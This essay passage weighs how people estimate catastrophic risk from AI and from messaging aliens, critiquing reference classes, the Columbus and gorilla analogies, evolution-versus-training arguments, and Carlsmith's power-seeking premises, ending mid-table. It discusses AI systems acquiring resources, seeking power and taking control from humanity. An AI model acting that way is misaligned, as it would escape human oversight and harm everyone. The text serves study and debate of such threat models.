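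| Dispute | Class | Record | Chance of catastrophe it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | New and more capable species | Many large animals died out after humans arrived | 6.7% | One species did nearly all the damage |
| AI | Inventions that looked threatening | No human extinction | 3.9% | Starting assumption supplies most of the figure |
| AI | Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered disease | No human extinction | 0.005% | Most of these threats have no aims |
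| AI | Transitions such as farming and industry | Two cases, no extinction | 25% | Two cases |
| AI | General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | No extinction | 5% for a list of twenty | None pursued aims of its own |
| AI | Failed predictions of doom | All failed | 1% for a list of a hundred | Mixes comet panics with careful arguments |
| Active SETI | Meetings between unequal societies | Often ruinous for the weaker side | High | Applies only if contact happens |
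| Active SETI | Scientific experiments once feared | No catastrophe | 17% for a list of four | Different physical causes |
| Active SETI | Ordinary radio use | Billions of transmissions, no known harm | Close to zero | Most signals are faint, and replies take decades |

Freitas-Groff's three figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The figures from Laplace's rule mostly reflect how many cases someone chose to list, and the examples of industry and farming do not justify a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

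The estimate can also vary widely within one reference class. About half of all species of large animal died out shortly after humans reached them, so one possible starting estimate is 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff points out that humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the others caused. Using the same extinction record, dividing by eight gives 6.25 per cent, and dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent. The record also provides few independent trials, since humans were involved in every extinction. He therefore adds mammals that people have introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and plant-eaters did not raise it.

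The class of threatening inventions has a similar flaw. Freitas-Groff selected inventions from a timeline if he could imagine them leading to near-extinction. He then used a variant of Laplace's rule, in which the risk after *n* cases without a catastrophe is 1/(2*n* + 2). With nine broad categories of invention, the risk is 5 per cent. If the inventions are counted individually, there are about eighty, and the risk falls to 0.6 per cent. He regards such figures as upper bounds because the calculation uses only the list.

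The estimate also depends on which outcome people count. Across his classes, the average chance of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 is between about 0.03 and 4 per cent, depending on how he averages. The average share of human resources that AI would control is between 16 and 26 per cent. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, so the extinction figures leave out part of what people fear.

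The classes for active SETI are harder to compare, because they concern different steps of the feared sequence. Meetings between unequal societies, of which Columbus's arrival is the usual example, could show how often contact goes badly, but not whether contact will happen. Opponents of sending messages who cite these meetings as a measure of the risk skip four of the five steps. Ordinary radio use covers the whole sequence, but the lack of harm from it so far is weak evidence of safety, for much the same reasons as with deliberate messages.

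Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, give a reason to expect any meeting to be unequal. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so a civilisation that can reach us has probably had advanced technology for much longer. This supports one feature of the class, the gap in strength, but doesn't show how the stronger side would behave. Like Charbonneau, they suspect writers on contact of projecting their own hopes and fears, so they lay out a wide range of scenarios. The list doesn't show how often each outcome would occur, and they warn that the relatively large number of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely.

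### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known argument about which reference class AI belongs in is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, users must learn to work with them, and organisations and laws must adapt, which can take decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

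In a newsletter guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, but their advice is sound only if AI resembles those other technologies in the ways that matter, so it implies that AI belongs in the same reference class. This claim is better than most such claims because it comes with a mechanism. They argue that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so people have many chances to step in.

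Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict how fast AI will change society and how much control people will keep, but not, as critics sometimes suppose, to estimate the chance of catastrophe. They think no useful reference class exists for that estimate, which is one of their reasons for considering extinction probabilities unfit for policy.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the resemblance in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the evidence for slow adoption comes from an older kind of AI, such as hospital software for detecting sepsis, which needed committees, contracts and training courses that a chatbot doesn't. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. In the project's view, the boldest users set the pace of adoption,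 and the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to a technology without using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing notes, and only about 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. These figures cover 2024 and 2025, and people may use later systems differently.

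Even slow adoption would answer only part of the worry. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, argues that it doesn't follow from gradual effects that AI continues the line of past technologies. That criticism is fair for misaligned AI. Electricity also spread slowly, but a misaligned AI would differ from it in pursuing aims. Slow adoption by hospitals, for example, would not protect against a dangerous system that could do its damage from inside the company that trained it.

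The deeper disagreement is about AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce systems so capable that comparisons with earlier technology stop being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie in institutions and the physical world, where better AI design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. That looks more likely now than when they wrote, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

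The AI Futures Project also warns about the outside view in general. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising curve of cases. "Base-raters" replied that the world rarely changes quickly, even if they could not say what would stop the virus, and they were badly wrong. The project also raises a counterexample, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. These two cases cannot show which approach works better overall. But the growthers could watch the virus spread in Wuhan and measure its speed, while the people who panicked over the comet had no such evidence. When people can observe a mechanism directly, that evidence should often outweigh a loose reference class.

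### Estimating alien hostility from human invasions

Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so the temptation to use a loose reference class is stronger in active SETI. In *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, Caballero (2022) uses human countries as the class and looks at the invasions they have started since 1915. He concludes that sending a message carries far less risk than an asteroid, and hopes the result will open an international debate about sending serious messages.

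He first calculates the share of all invasions started by each of 51 countries. The United States started 14 of 158, or 8.9 per cent. He then multiplies each country's share by its share of world military spending, which he uses as a measure of capability. The United States accounts for 38 per cent of that spending, so its result is 3.4 per cent. The results for all 51 countries add up to about 5.14 per cent. He divides this total by 195, the number of countries in the world, and gets 0.026 per cent, which he calls the probability that humanity as it is now would invade an inhabited planet.

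The 5.14 per cent is the chance that an invasion and a dollar of military spending, each picked at random, belong to the same country, not the probability of an invasion. Because it is calculated only from shares, it would be the same if every country had started ten times as many invasions. Dividing it by 195 does not turn it into a rate per year or per encounter, and the result would fall if some peaceful countries split in two, even though nobody had become less warlike. The weighted-average formula that Caballero prints also requires dividing by the sum of the weights, about 0.89. That would give 5.8 per cent, which is still an average share of invasions.

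His data can answer several clearer questions:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of countries invaded another at least once? | 51 ÷ 195 | 26% |
| How many invasions did the average country start per year? | 158 ÷ (195 × 107) | 0.008 |
| How many times did one given country invade another given country over the whole period? | 158 ÷ (195 × 194) | 0.004 |
| Caballero's figure | 5.14% ÷ 195 | 0.026% |

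Somebody else could also have defined the class differently. It starts in 1915, which leaves out most of Europe's colonial conquests, the cases that opponents of sending messages usually have in mind. Caballero counts a large plan to occupy several countries as one invasion, and for the world wars he counts only the countries that began them.

Caballero then raises the figure slightly to 0.028 per cent, to be cautious, and projects it into the future. Invasions have fallen by about 1.15 per cent a year over fifty years, while energy use has grown by 2.24 per cent a year. At that rate of growth, humanity would become a "Type 1" civilisation, one that uses some 10¹⁶ watts, in about 260 years. If invasions kept falling until then, the figure would shrink to 0.0014 per cent. This assumes that a fifty-year trend in human history will last five times as long, and that aliens with the same energy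 supply will have become equally peaceful.

Finally he multiplies by the number of civilisations in the galaxy, for which he uses a high estimate of 15,785, and divides by a minimum of 40 billion habitable planets, to get the chance that a hostile civilisation lives on the planet that receives the message. Here he makes an arithmetical mistake:

15,785 × 0.0014% ÷ 40,000,000,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ %

He gives 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ %, which is a hundred times too high. He says that people could send 18 messages before the risk equalled that of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, or 18,000 before it equalled that of a one-kilometre asteroid. Correcting the error strengthens his case, because it raises these limits to about 1,800 and 1.8 million.

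The comparison also fails because the asteroid figure, one in a hundred million, is a risk per year, while the other is a risk per message. At most, he has found how many messages a year would match the yearly risk from asteroids, not how many messages people could ever send. And the asteroid risk exists whether or not anyone transmits, so each message adds to it.

His reassuring result depends almost entirely on the odd figure he starts with, 0.026 per cent. If we replace it with the 26 per cent of countries that have invaded another, and keep everything else, including the fall in invasions and the number of planets, the risk rises to about one in 200 million per message. People could then send only about two messages a year, instead of 1,800, before the risk matched that of a large asteroid impact. We have no good reason to trust either percentage as a guide to aliens.

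### Testing a class and mixing several

A reference class deserves more weight if the causes that produced its frequency are also present in the new case. Railways pass this test because a new line has much the same contractors, ground and politics as the old ones. Newly capable species pass in part. Humans took over habitats without regard for the animals living there, and people fear that AI would do something similar, but AI would not evolve as an animal does. Experiments that people once feared do badly, because a particle collider's safety depends on physics that has nothing to do with an alien's intentions. Ordinary radio use shares the physics of active SETI, but if its signals were too faint for aliens to hear, the lack of harm so far is not evidence of how aliens would respond to a signal they could hear.

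The class must also contain enough independent cases, which the extinctions of large animals do not provide. The third test is whether the author wrote down the start date, the definition of a case and the denominator before counting anything, which leaves less room to steer towards a favourite answer. If Caballero had first asked a historian with no interest in aliens to define an invasion and choose the period, readers would have less reason to question the 1915 start date. People can apply a simpler version of this test to themselves by asking whether they would have accepted the same class if it had given the opposite result.

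Several classes may pass these tests partly and none completely. A person can then spread her confidence over them instead of choosing one. She gives each class a weight, the probability that it is the right guide, multiplies it by the frequency in that class and adds up the results. Here two people do this with Freitas-Groff's figures:

| | New species (6.7%) | Threatening inventions (3.9%) | Known threats (0.005%) | Combined risk |
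|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | weight 50% | weight 30% | weight 20% | 4.5% |
| Doubtful person | weight 5% | weight 15% | weight 80% | 0.9% |

If each person had picked a single favourite reference class, their answers would have differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Their weighted averages differ by a factor of five, and they can argue about particular weights. But the alarming classes dominate the averages. The doubtful person put 80 per cent of her weight on asteroids and similar hazards, yet almost all of her 0.9 per cent comes from the other two columns. Anyone can raise such an average by insisting on a little weight for another alarming class.

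A geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root, gives small figures more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent is about 5 per cent, and their geometric mean is 1 per cent. When Freitas-Groff pooled all his classes, the ordinary average gave 3.75 per cent and the geometric mean about 0.03 per cent. If the weights are probabilities that a class is the right one, the rules of probability require the ordinary average. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's estimates of the same thing.

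Mixing reference classes helps less for active SETI. Someone unsure whether the chance that contact would end badly is 50 per cent or 5 per cent can average the two, but they differ only by a factor of ten. She would still need the probability that a message leads to contact at all, which can't be estimated from human encounters.

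## Arguing from analogy

A reference class needs many cases, but an analogy can work with only one. Caballero counted 158 invasions to estimate how often the strong attack the weak. Hawking compared alien contact with a single encounter, the arrival of Columbus, to argue that what ruined the people of the Americas could ruin everybody. This kind of argument applies a known cause, rather than a frequency, to a new case, so it fails if the new case lacks that cause, however many other features match.

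### How to test an analogy

Philosophers call the known case in an analogy the source and the new case the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting shared properties doesn't measure an analogy's strength, as John Stuart Mill believed it could. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that they agree in the next one. But nobody can say what counts as one property, and whoever makes the argument chooses which properties to list.

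In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, get their light from it, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. His list was accurate, but apart from sunlight nothing on it helps to explain why the Earth has life. Galileo had done better with a single similarity. Through his telescope he saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The same thing happens on Earth when the rising sun lights mountain tops, so he concluded that the Moon has mountains, and he made a reasonable estimate of their height. He knew what caused the effect on Earth and had good reason to think that light and shadow worked the same way on the Moon.

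In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out conditions for a good analogy between a known case (the source) and a new one (the target). The two must share observable features, and those features must be causally connected to the outcome in the source. The analogy fails if the target is known to lack something essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. On Hesse's account, they had to give up that analogy once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, can appear and disappear. Paul Bartha's 2010 version drops the need for observable resemblance, which mathematical analogies lack. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome, and no critical difference that would stop that connection from holding in the target. For AI risk and active SETI, this means asking what caused the harm in the known case and whether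 that cause is present in the new one.

### The weak meeting the strong

Both disputes rely on stories in which a weaker group meets a stronger one and suffers. In active SETI the story is usually the European conquest of the Americas. Varsity's *Alien attack on earth is possible, says Stephen Hawking* reports that Hawking also suggested a cause, since he expected any species that had mastered space travel to have used up its own planet and to be looking for more. Jared Diamond, who writes on the history of human societies, had already used the conquest in *The Third Chimpanzee* (1991). He compared the Arecibo message to the folly of Atahualpa, the captive Inca emperor, who told the Spaniards about the riches of his capital and gave them guides for the journey.

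In the AI dispute, the analogy compares people facing more intelligent machines to apes facing people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans share an ancestor, the human line became more intelligent, and whether gorillas survive now depends on what people decide. Russell (2022) makes the argument without the analogy in *If We Succeed*. He reasons that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that people are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves, so they will have to find a way to keep power, forever, over something more powerful than they are.

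Testing the Columbus analogy requires knowing why the Europeans won. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of an army of about 80,000. Diamond's explanation in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) includes steel weapons, horses, ocean-going ships and, above all, diseases to which the Americans had no resistance. The table adds some other familiar causes. Its last two columns are judgements made for comparison and do not come from Diamond.

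| What harmed the people of the Americas | Across interstellar distance | In an AI system that people build and train |
|---|---|---|
| A large gap in strength | Survives, since an ETI that can reach Earth is probably far ahead | Survives if developers achieve what they are attempting |
| Proximity: ships crossed in weeks and returned with more men | Mostly gone, since even a fast probe from Luyten's Star would take over a century | Stronger, since the system runs on machines people depend on |
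| Competition for land, gold and labour | Weak, since uninhabited planets and asteroids hold the same raw materials | Partly survives, as competition for hardware, electricity and money |
| Disease | Mostly gone, since the germs spread easily between people | Gone as an accident, possible as a weapon |
| Intent to conquer | Unknown | Depends on training |
| Local allies, who did much of the fighting in Mexico | Gone, unless people follow instructions in a reply | Survives, since people give useful systems access |

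Most of the causes behind the Columbus analogy don't apply to contact between stars. Even the resource shortage Hawking described is doubtful. Baum and colleagues discuss the possibility that civilisations which expand fast exhaust their resources and collapse, which would leave mainly slow ones. They also point out that orders and reports would take years to travel between stars, which may make an interstellar war too hard to coordinate. Diamond's comparison has a similar weakness. Atahualpa's information was dangerous because the Spaniards were already in Peru, armed, and holding him prisoner. By sending a message, we would reveal our location to somebody many light-years away who may have no means of coming.

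A gap in strength and an unknown intent remain. Gertz emphasizes the gap, and Wright and Oman-Reagan quote his remark that a modern army could annihilate the best Roman legion in minutes, and Napoleon's armies too. He is right that a technological lead of a few centuries can be overwhelming, but neither the lead nor the conquest of Peru is evidence of what an ETI would want.

More of the causes carry over to AI in the gorilla analogy. People cleared forests for farms and mines and hunted gorillas for meat, though hardly anyone has ever wanted to get rid of them. The harm did not require hostility, so fearing AI does not require assuming that a machine would hate people. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* predicts competition even without hostility, because resources and freedom from interference would help a capable machine reach almost any fixed objective. If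 that argument is sound, it applies to machines directly, and the gorilla analogy only illustrates it.

Writers on aliens have since adopted the same reasoning. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, assumes that every rational agent seeks to preserve itself and gain resources, and concludes that an advanced civilisation would have reason to gather information about others and remove threats. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people have neglected the possible threat from an alien AI. If the aliens are machines, a mistake in the argument about AI is also a mistake in the argument about aliens.

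The gorilla problem also has weak points. Intelligence alone may not have given people their power over gorillas, since a lone person in a forest is no match for a gorilla. People gained that power through numbers, language, and the tools and knowledge they built up over thousands of years. For the analogy to hold, AI would need similar advantages, and it may well have them. Russell expects every copy of a general-purpose system to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race.

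The other, more serious weakness is that no ape designed the first humans, chose their aims or tested them. Russell says that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had put into the machine, because they are unable to specify what they want completely and correctly. His proposed remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want and so defers to them. Gorillas never had that option, so his solution depends on the largest difference between the two cases. The gorilla problem is a good reason to think a gap in ability is dangerous if nobody does anything about it, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the weaker party builds the stronger one and is trying to make it safe.

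### The claim that advanced minds are benign

Optimists have their own version of the argument. Carl Sagan and the astronomer William Newman argued in 1983 that every civilisation that invents weapons of mass destruction must either control its aggression or destroy itself. Old civilisations, the kind we are likely to meet, would therefore have learned restraint. The SETI astronomer Jill Tarter answered Hawking similarly in a 2016 interview that Wright and Oman-Reagan quote. It made no sense to her that a civilisation far older than ours would still be aggressive, because surviving so long and limiting its population would require cooperation. In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, Tough went further and expected advanced aliens to want to give younger civilisations significant help.

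This argument is stronger than a bare comparison with Columbus because it gives a mechanism, but the mechanism only removes civilisations that turn their weapons on themselves. A civilisation could avoid doing that and still attack others, as Rome kept the peace among its provinces while it fought its neighbours. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilisations, which value only their own members' lives or happiness, from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. Either kind could survive the invention of nuclear weapons. A civilisation might also have lasted so long because it acted against possible rivals early. If aliens vary as people do, a restrained majority would not be enough, since a single faction could do the harm.

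In the AI dispute, optimists claim that greater intelligence brings better values, because a mind that reasons well enough will work out how it ought to behave and then behave that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom usually replies with the orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could fully understand what people consider right without having the goal of doing it, much as a con artist can understand kindness well enough to exploit it.

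The orthogonality thesis is probably true, but it is often used to support conclusions it doesn't establish. It is about which minds are possible in principle, while the dispute is about which minds training tends to produce. People who accept the thesis can therefore still disagree completely about the danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, accepts in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that goals are separate from intelligence, and he finds this reassuring. He argues that people want to dominate each other because natural selection made them competitive, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine the same desire. Russell's argument about resources is the natural answer to Pinker, because a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake.

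It also doesn't answer Sagan and Newman's argument, which is about survival. Whatever the relation between intelligence and goals, the surviving civilisations could be restrained because all the unrestrained ones have died out. Their argument offers little comfort about AI, because a newly trained model has not survived thousands of years with its own weapons.

### Partial histories

Fearful and hopeful people both draw on popular accounts of human history. Wright and Oman-Reagan, citing the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, object that these accounts are already politicised and partial. The idea that societies climb from primitive and violent to advanced and enlightened comes from nineteenth-century theories of social evolution, which social scientists have abandoned. Anyone who expects aliens to be wise because they are old may be relying on this idea. The film *Mars Attacks!* satirises the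 same inference when an expert assures the American president that the Martians must be peaceful because they are advanced.

The stories of conquest are selective too. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart wrote that aliens would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth", and his "we" excludes the people who were colonised. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke compared future settlers of Mars to the learned passengers of the *Mayflower*. Over half of those passengers died within six months of landing, and the Wampanoag taught the colonists how to farm and hunt the local food. Someone who bases the analogy on Plymouth in 1621 will conclude that travellers arrive weak and depend on their hosts, at least until the war of 1675. Fiction adds precedents of both kinds, with helpful aliens in *Contact* and invaders in *Independence Day*.

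Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) makes the more basic objection that all these encounters were between humans. People can look up what happened to cultures that met superior technology, but they have no precedent for meeting an entirely different kind of being.

The gorilla problem also depends on a choice of example. Dogs, like gorillas, met a more intelligent species, and hundreds of millions of dogs are alive today. They live on human terms, so their case is not very comforting, but it is as real as that of the gorillas. Anyone who treats one encounter as the obvious precedent should therefore explain why its causes, rather than those of some other encounter, would be at work again. This does not show that the conquest of Peru was less terrible than people say, or that its causes were imaginary.

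### Russell's email from the aliens

One analogy links the two disputes directly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity replies with an automatic out-of-office message. An earlier version appeared in The Independent on 1 May 2014, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which Russell wrote with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In that version, humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here and promises to leave the lights on. The four scientists said that this was more or less what was happening with AI.

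The story relies on readers being alarmed by the aliens, and not everyone would be. Centauri Dreams cites a 2002 Roper poll in which most Americans said they would be comfortable with, or even excited about, the discovery of an extraterrestrial culture. Discovering aliens is less frightening than having them arrive, but the poll suggests that fewer people share the intuition Russell relies on than he assumes.

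In the email scenario, people also know that the newcomers exist, are superior and will come within a known period. In 2014 nobody could say any of this about machines that surpass people at most intellectual work. This difference has shrunk, since capable systems now exist and companies say they intend to build much more capable ones, but people can still only guess at the date and the final level of ability.

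The most important difference is that people can shape AI in advance, but not the aliens. They can study the inside of an AI system, change its aims, or decide not to build the next model, which is the equivalent of telling the alien fleet to turn round. This gives them a better chance than they would have against the aliens, and it also makes doing nothing harder to excuse. On this point, the case for preparing is therefore stronger for AI than it is in the alien story.

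The analogy between AI and aliens supports the conclusion that people should prepare for something powerful whose aims they cannot be sure of, because that conclusion depends only on the power and the uncertainty. The scientists' complaint that little serious research was under way outside a few non-profit institutes was fair in 2014, but the leading AI companies now do such research. The analogy does not support the conclusion that an AI's aims would be as foreign as an alien's. The aliens' aims are a mystery because no human had any part in forming them, whereas people do help form an AI's aims.

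Opponents of active SETI can't use the email to support their own case. Its premise is that the aliens can reach Earth in a few decades, which is one of the things the opponents would have to prove.

### Evolution as a precedent for training

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares training an AI to natural selection. Natural selection favoured whatever genes left the most copies. For our ancestors, a sweet taste was a sign of energy-rich food, so those who liked sweet things tended to leave more descendants. But selection gave people a liking for sweetness, not a wish to have as many descendants as possible. When people became able to make what they liked, they made ice cream, and later sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. They also invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI will go the same way, and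 that the goals a system ends up with may lead it away from what its developers were scoring as soon as it has new options.

The analogy between natural selection and AI training does better on Hesse's and Bartha's tests than the Columbus comparison. Its source has a clear cause: selection acts on results, and many different aims produce the same results until circumstances change. Training also acts on results, so the same cause appears to be present there, at least in outline. People disagree about whether some critical difference between selection and training keeps that cause from having the same effect.

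Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that comparing evolution to AI training matches up the wrong processes. Evolution changed genes, which set up a brain that then learned for decades, whereas training changes the network itself. Pope thinks a better analogy is what a person learns within one lifetime, and people tend to come to value the kinds of things that have rewarded them. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a 2025 review of the book that training, unlike evolution, is directed by people trying to produce particular aims. Developers can choose the situations a system learns from, check how it behaves in new ones and train it again. If so, dog breeding may be a better analogy than natural selection.

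Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the breeder analogy that developers can observe a system's behavior much more easily than its goals. They add that a system strong enough to overpower people would have options that no earlier test had really offered it, just as sucralose was never available to ancestral humans. Breeders also don't have to get temperament right by a deadline, because their dogs will never be able to overpower a whole country. Researchers can test parts of this disagreement on real models, but nobody can test the Columbus analogy that way.

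Pope's objection seems to weaken the analogy without destroying it, because learning within a lifetime also produces people whose values surprise those who raised them. But the analogy supports a much weaker claim than the book's title. It is a reason to expect that a system's aims may differ from the intended ones, but we can infer little from it about how far they will differ. People use contraception, yet most still love their children, and there are eight billion people. To get from slightly wrong aims to everyone's death, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that a powerful enough system with almost any wrong aim would leave no room for humans. That claim rests on an argument about resources like Russell's, and evolution provides no example of it.

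### What an analogy can add to a prior

Bayes' rule changes a probability when new evidence arrives, and an analogy usually contains none. Hawking's audience, for example, already knew what had happened after 1492. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's suggestion that an analogy can instead help to set the prior, by showing that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a probability that later evidence could raise. Darwin described his own use of analogy in much the same way. He wrote in 1860 that the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then checked how many facts it explained.

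In a case from medicine, the analogy also came before the evidence. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound, and their tails curved into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might be a painkiller too. The analogy was a good reason to test the compound, but it was the later tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people that gave reason to believe he was right.

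An analogy can do more when people know the cause and have evidence about whether it is present in the target. The prior then has two parts:

chance of harm = (chance the cause is present × chance of harm if it is) + (chance it is absent × chance of harm if it is absent)

Suppose two people agree that harm is 90 per cent likely if the cause is present in the target case and 5 per cent likely if it isn't. One thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cause is present, so her prior for harm is 22 per cent. The other thinks there is an 80 per cent chance, so his is 73 per cent. The source case can at most help them estimate the 90 per cent. They disagree only about how likely the cause is to be present in the target case, and no amount of detail about Peru or gorillas can settle that.

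In active SETI, we have no evidence about what an ETI would want. The Columbus comparison shows that contact could be ruinous, which hardly anyone denies, and it should move a prior very little beyond that. The same applies to Sagan's more hopeful picture of civilizations that survive because they have learned restraint. The analogies for AI deserve somewhat more weight because some of the causes they rely on are visibly present: people are trying to create the gap in ability, the systems run on machines we depend on, and training selects by results. This is enough to rule out a prior close to zero but not to justify one close to certainty, because the most important cause is the aims a system gets from its training, and comparisons with gorillas or evolution can't establish what those will be.

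## Probabilities built from steps and from expert judgement

People who cannot estimate a probability from past cases can instead split the feared event into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results, a method called decomposition. They can also ask well-informed people for an overall judgement.

Decomposition works well when people know something about each step. Suppose a traveller has a 30 per cent chance of landing late, and a 50 per cent chance of missing her connection if she does. Her chance of missing it because of a late landing is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. The 50 per cent has to be the chance given that she lands late. Her chance on an average day is much lower, and using it instead would make the answer far too small.

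### The value of sending a message

Haqq-Misra and colleagues decompose the consequences of sending a message to the stars. They start with the probability that an ETI detects it:

*p_d* = (*V*/*V_g*) × *N* × *f_d*

*V* is the volume of space within which a listener could detect the signal, and *V_g* is the volume of the galaxy. *N* is the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and *f_d* is the share of them that have radio telescopes able to pick up a signal that bright. If civilisations are spread evenly through the galaxy, the expected number within range is *V*/*V_g* × *N*, and multiplying by *f_d* gives the expected number that could detect the signal. When this number is far below one, it is almost the same as the probability that at least one such civilisation exists.

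Suppose a signal covers a millionth of the galaxy and half of all civilisations listen. Then *p_d* is 0.5 per cent if *N* is 10,000, as Drake later estimated, and 0.0005 per cent if *N* is 10, the estimate from the 1961 meeting. People can change only *V*, by choosing how strong a signal to send.

The next quantity, ⟨*M*⟩, is the average effect of a response on humanity:

⟨*M*⟩ = *p_B* × *M_B* + *p_H* × *M_H*

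Here *p_B* is the probability that the response benefits humanity and *M_B* is the size of the benefit. *p_H* is the probability that it does harm, and *M_H* is the size of the harm, written as a negative number. A response could also have no effect, which adds nothing to the sum. The value of sending is then

*U* = *p_d* × ⟨*M*⟩ + *M_M* − *M_C*

*M_M* stands for benefits that need no reply, such as getting the public interested in science, and *M_C* for the cost of transmitting.

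Haqq-Misra and colleagues decline to estimate ⟨*M*⟩. Nobody has observed an ETI, so there is no evidence to constrain any of the four quantities in it. Invented numbers show that its sign depends on the values chosen. With a 10 per cent chance of a benefit worth 1 unit and a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 5 units, ⟨*M*⟩ is +0.05 and contact looks worthwhile. If the harm is 20 units instead, ⟨*M*⟩ is −0.1. Someone who fears extinction might put the harm at a million units, and then even a very small *p_H* makes ⟨*M*⟩ negative. Better estimates of detection cannot settle whether contact would be good or bad, because *p_d* is never negative and so affects only how much a message matters.

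The full equation also multiplies *p_d* × ⟨*M*⟩ by a factor Λ (lambda), which is 0 if civilisations typically die out before a signal could reach their nearest neighbour, and 1 otherwise. On the 1961 estimates, the nearest neighbour is about 15,000 light-years away and a civilisation lasts 10,000 years, so Λ is 0 and a message can lead to neither conquest nor conversation. On Drake's later estimates, the nearest neighbour is about 2,500 light-years away and Λ is 1. Doubling the distance would be a fairer test, since a reply has to make the return journey, but neither result would change.

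For messages fainter than Earth's leakage, the paper argues that the unknown ⟨*M*⟩ hardly matters, because such messages barely raise the chance of detection. It concludes that people should keep sending them for their educational value, but reaches no verdict on stronger messages. The conclusion suited Lone Signal, which sent faint messages from the public, funded the research and asked for its transmitter to be included. The authors declare their independence, and readers can check the reasoning.

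A later paper by Haqq-Misra alone, *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, says the dispute depends on whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative, and claims to prove that only detecting an ETI could settle this. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program. To prove that another question is as hard, one has to show that answering it would also solve the halting problem. The paper shows only the reverse, that solving the halting problem would reveal whether a procedure for judging messages would ever reach a verdict. That is true of easy questions too, so the proof fails. Its conclusion may still be roughly right, simply because we know nothing about any ETI's intentions.

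### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition in the AI dispute is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It gives a probability for each step in estimating the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. Each percentage in the middle column assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

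| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
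| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
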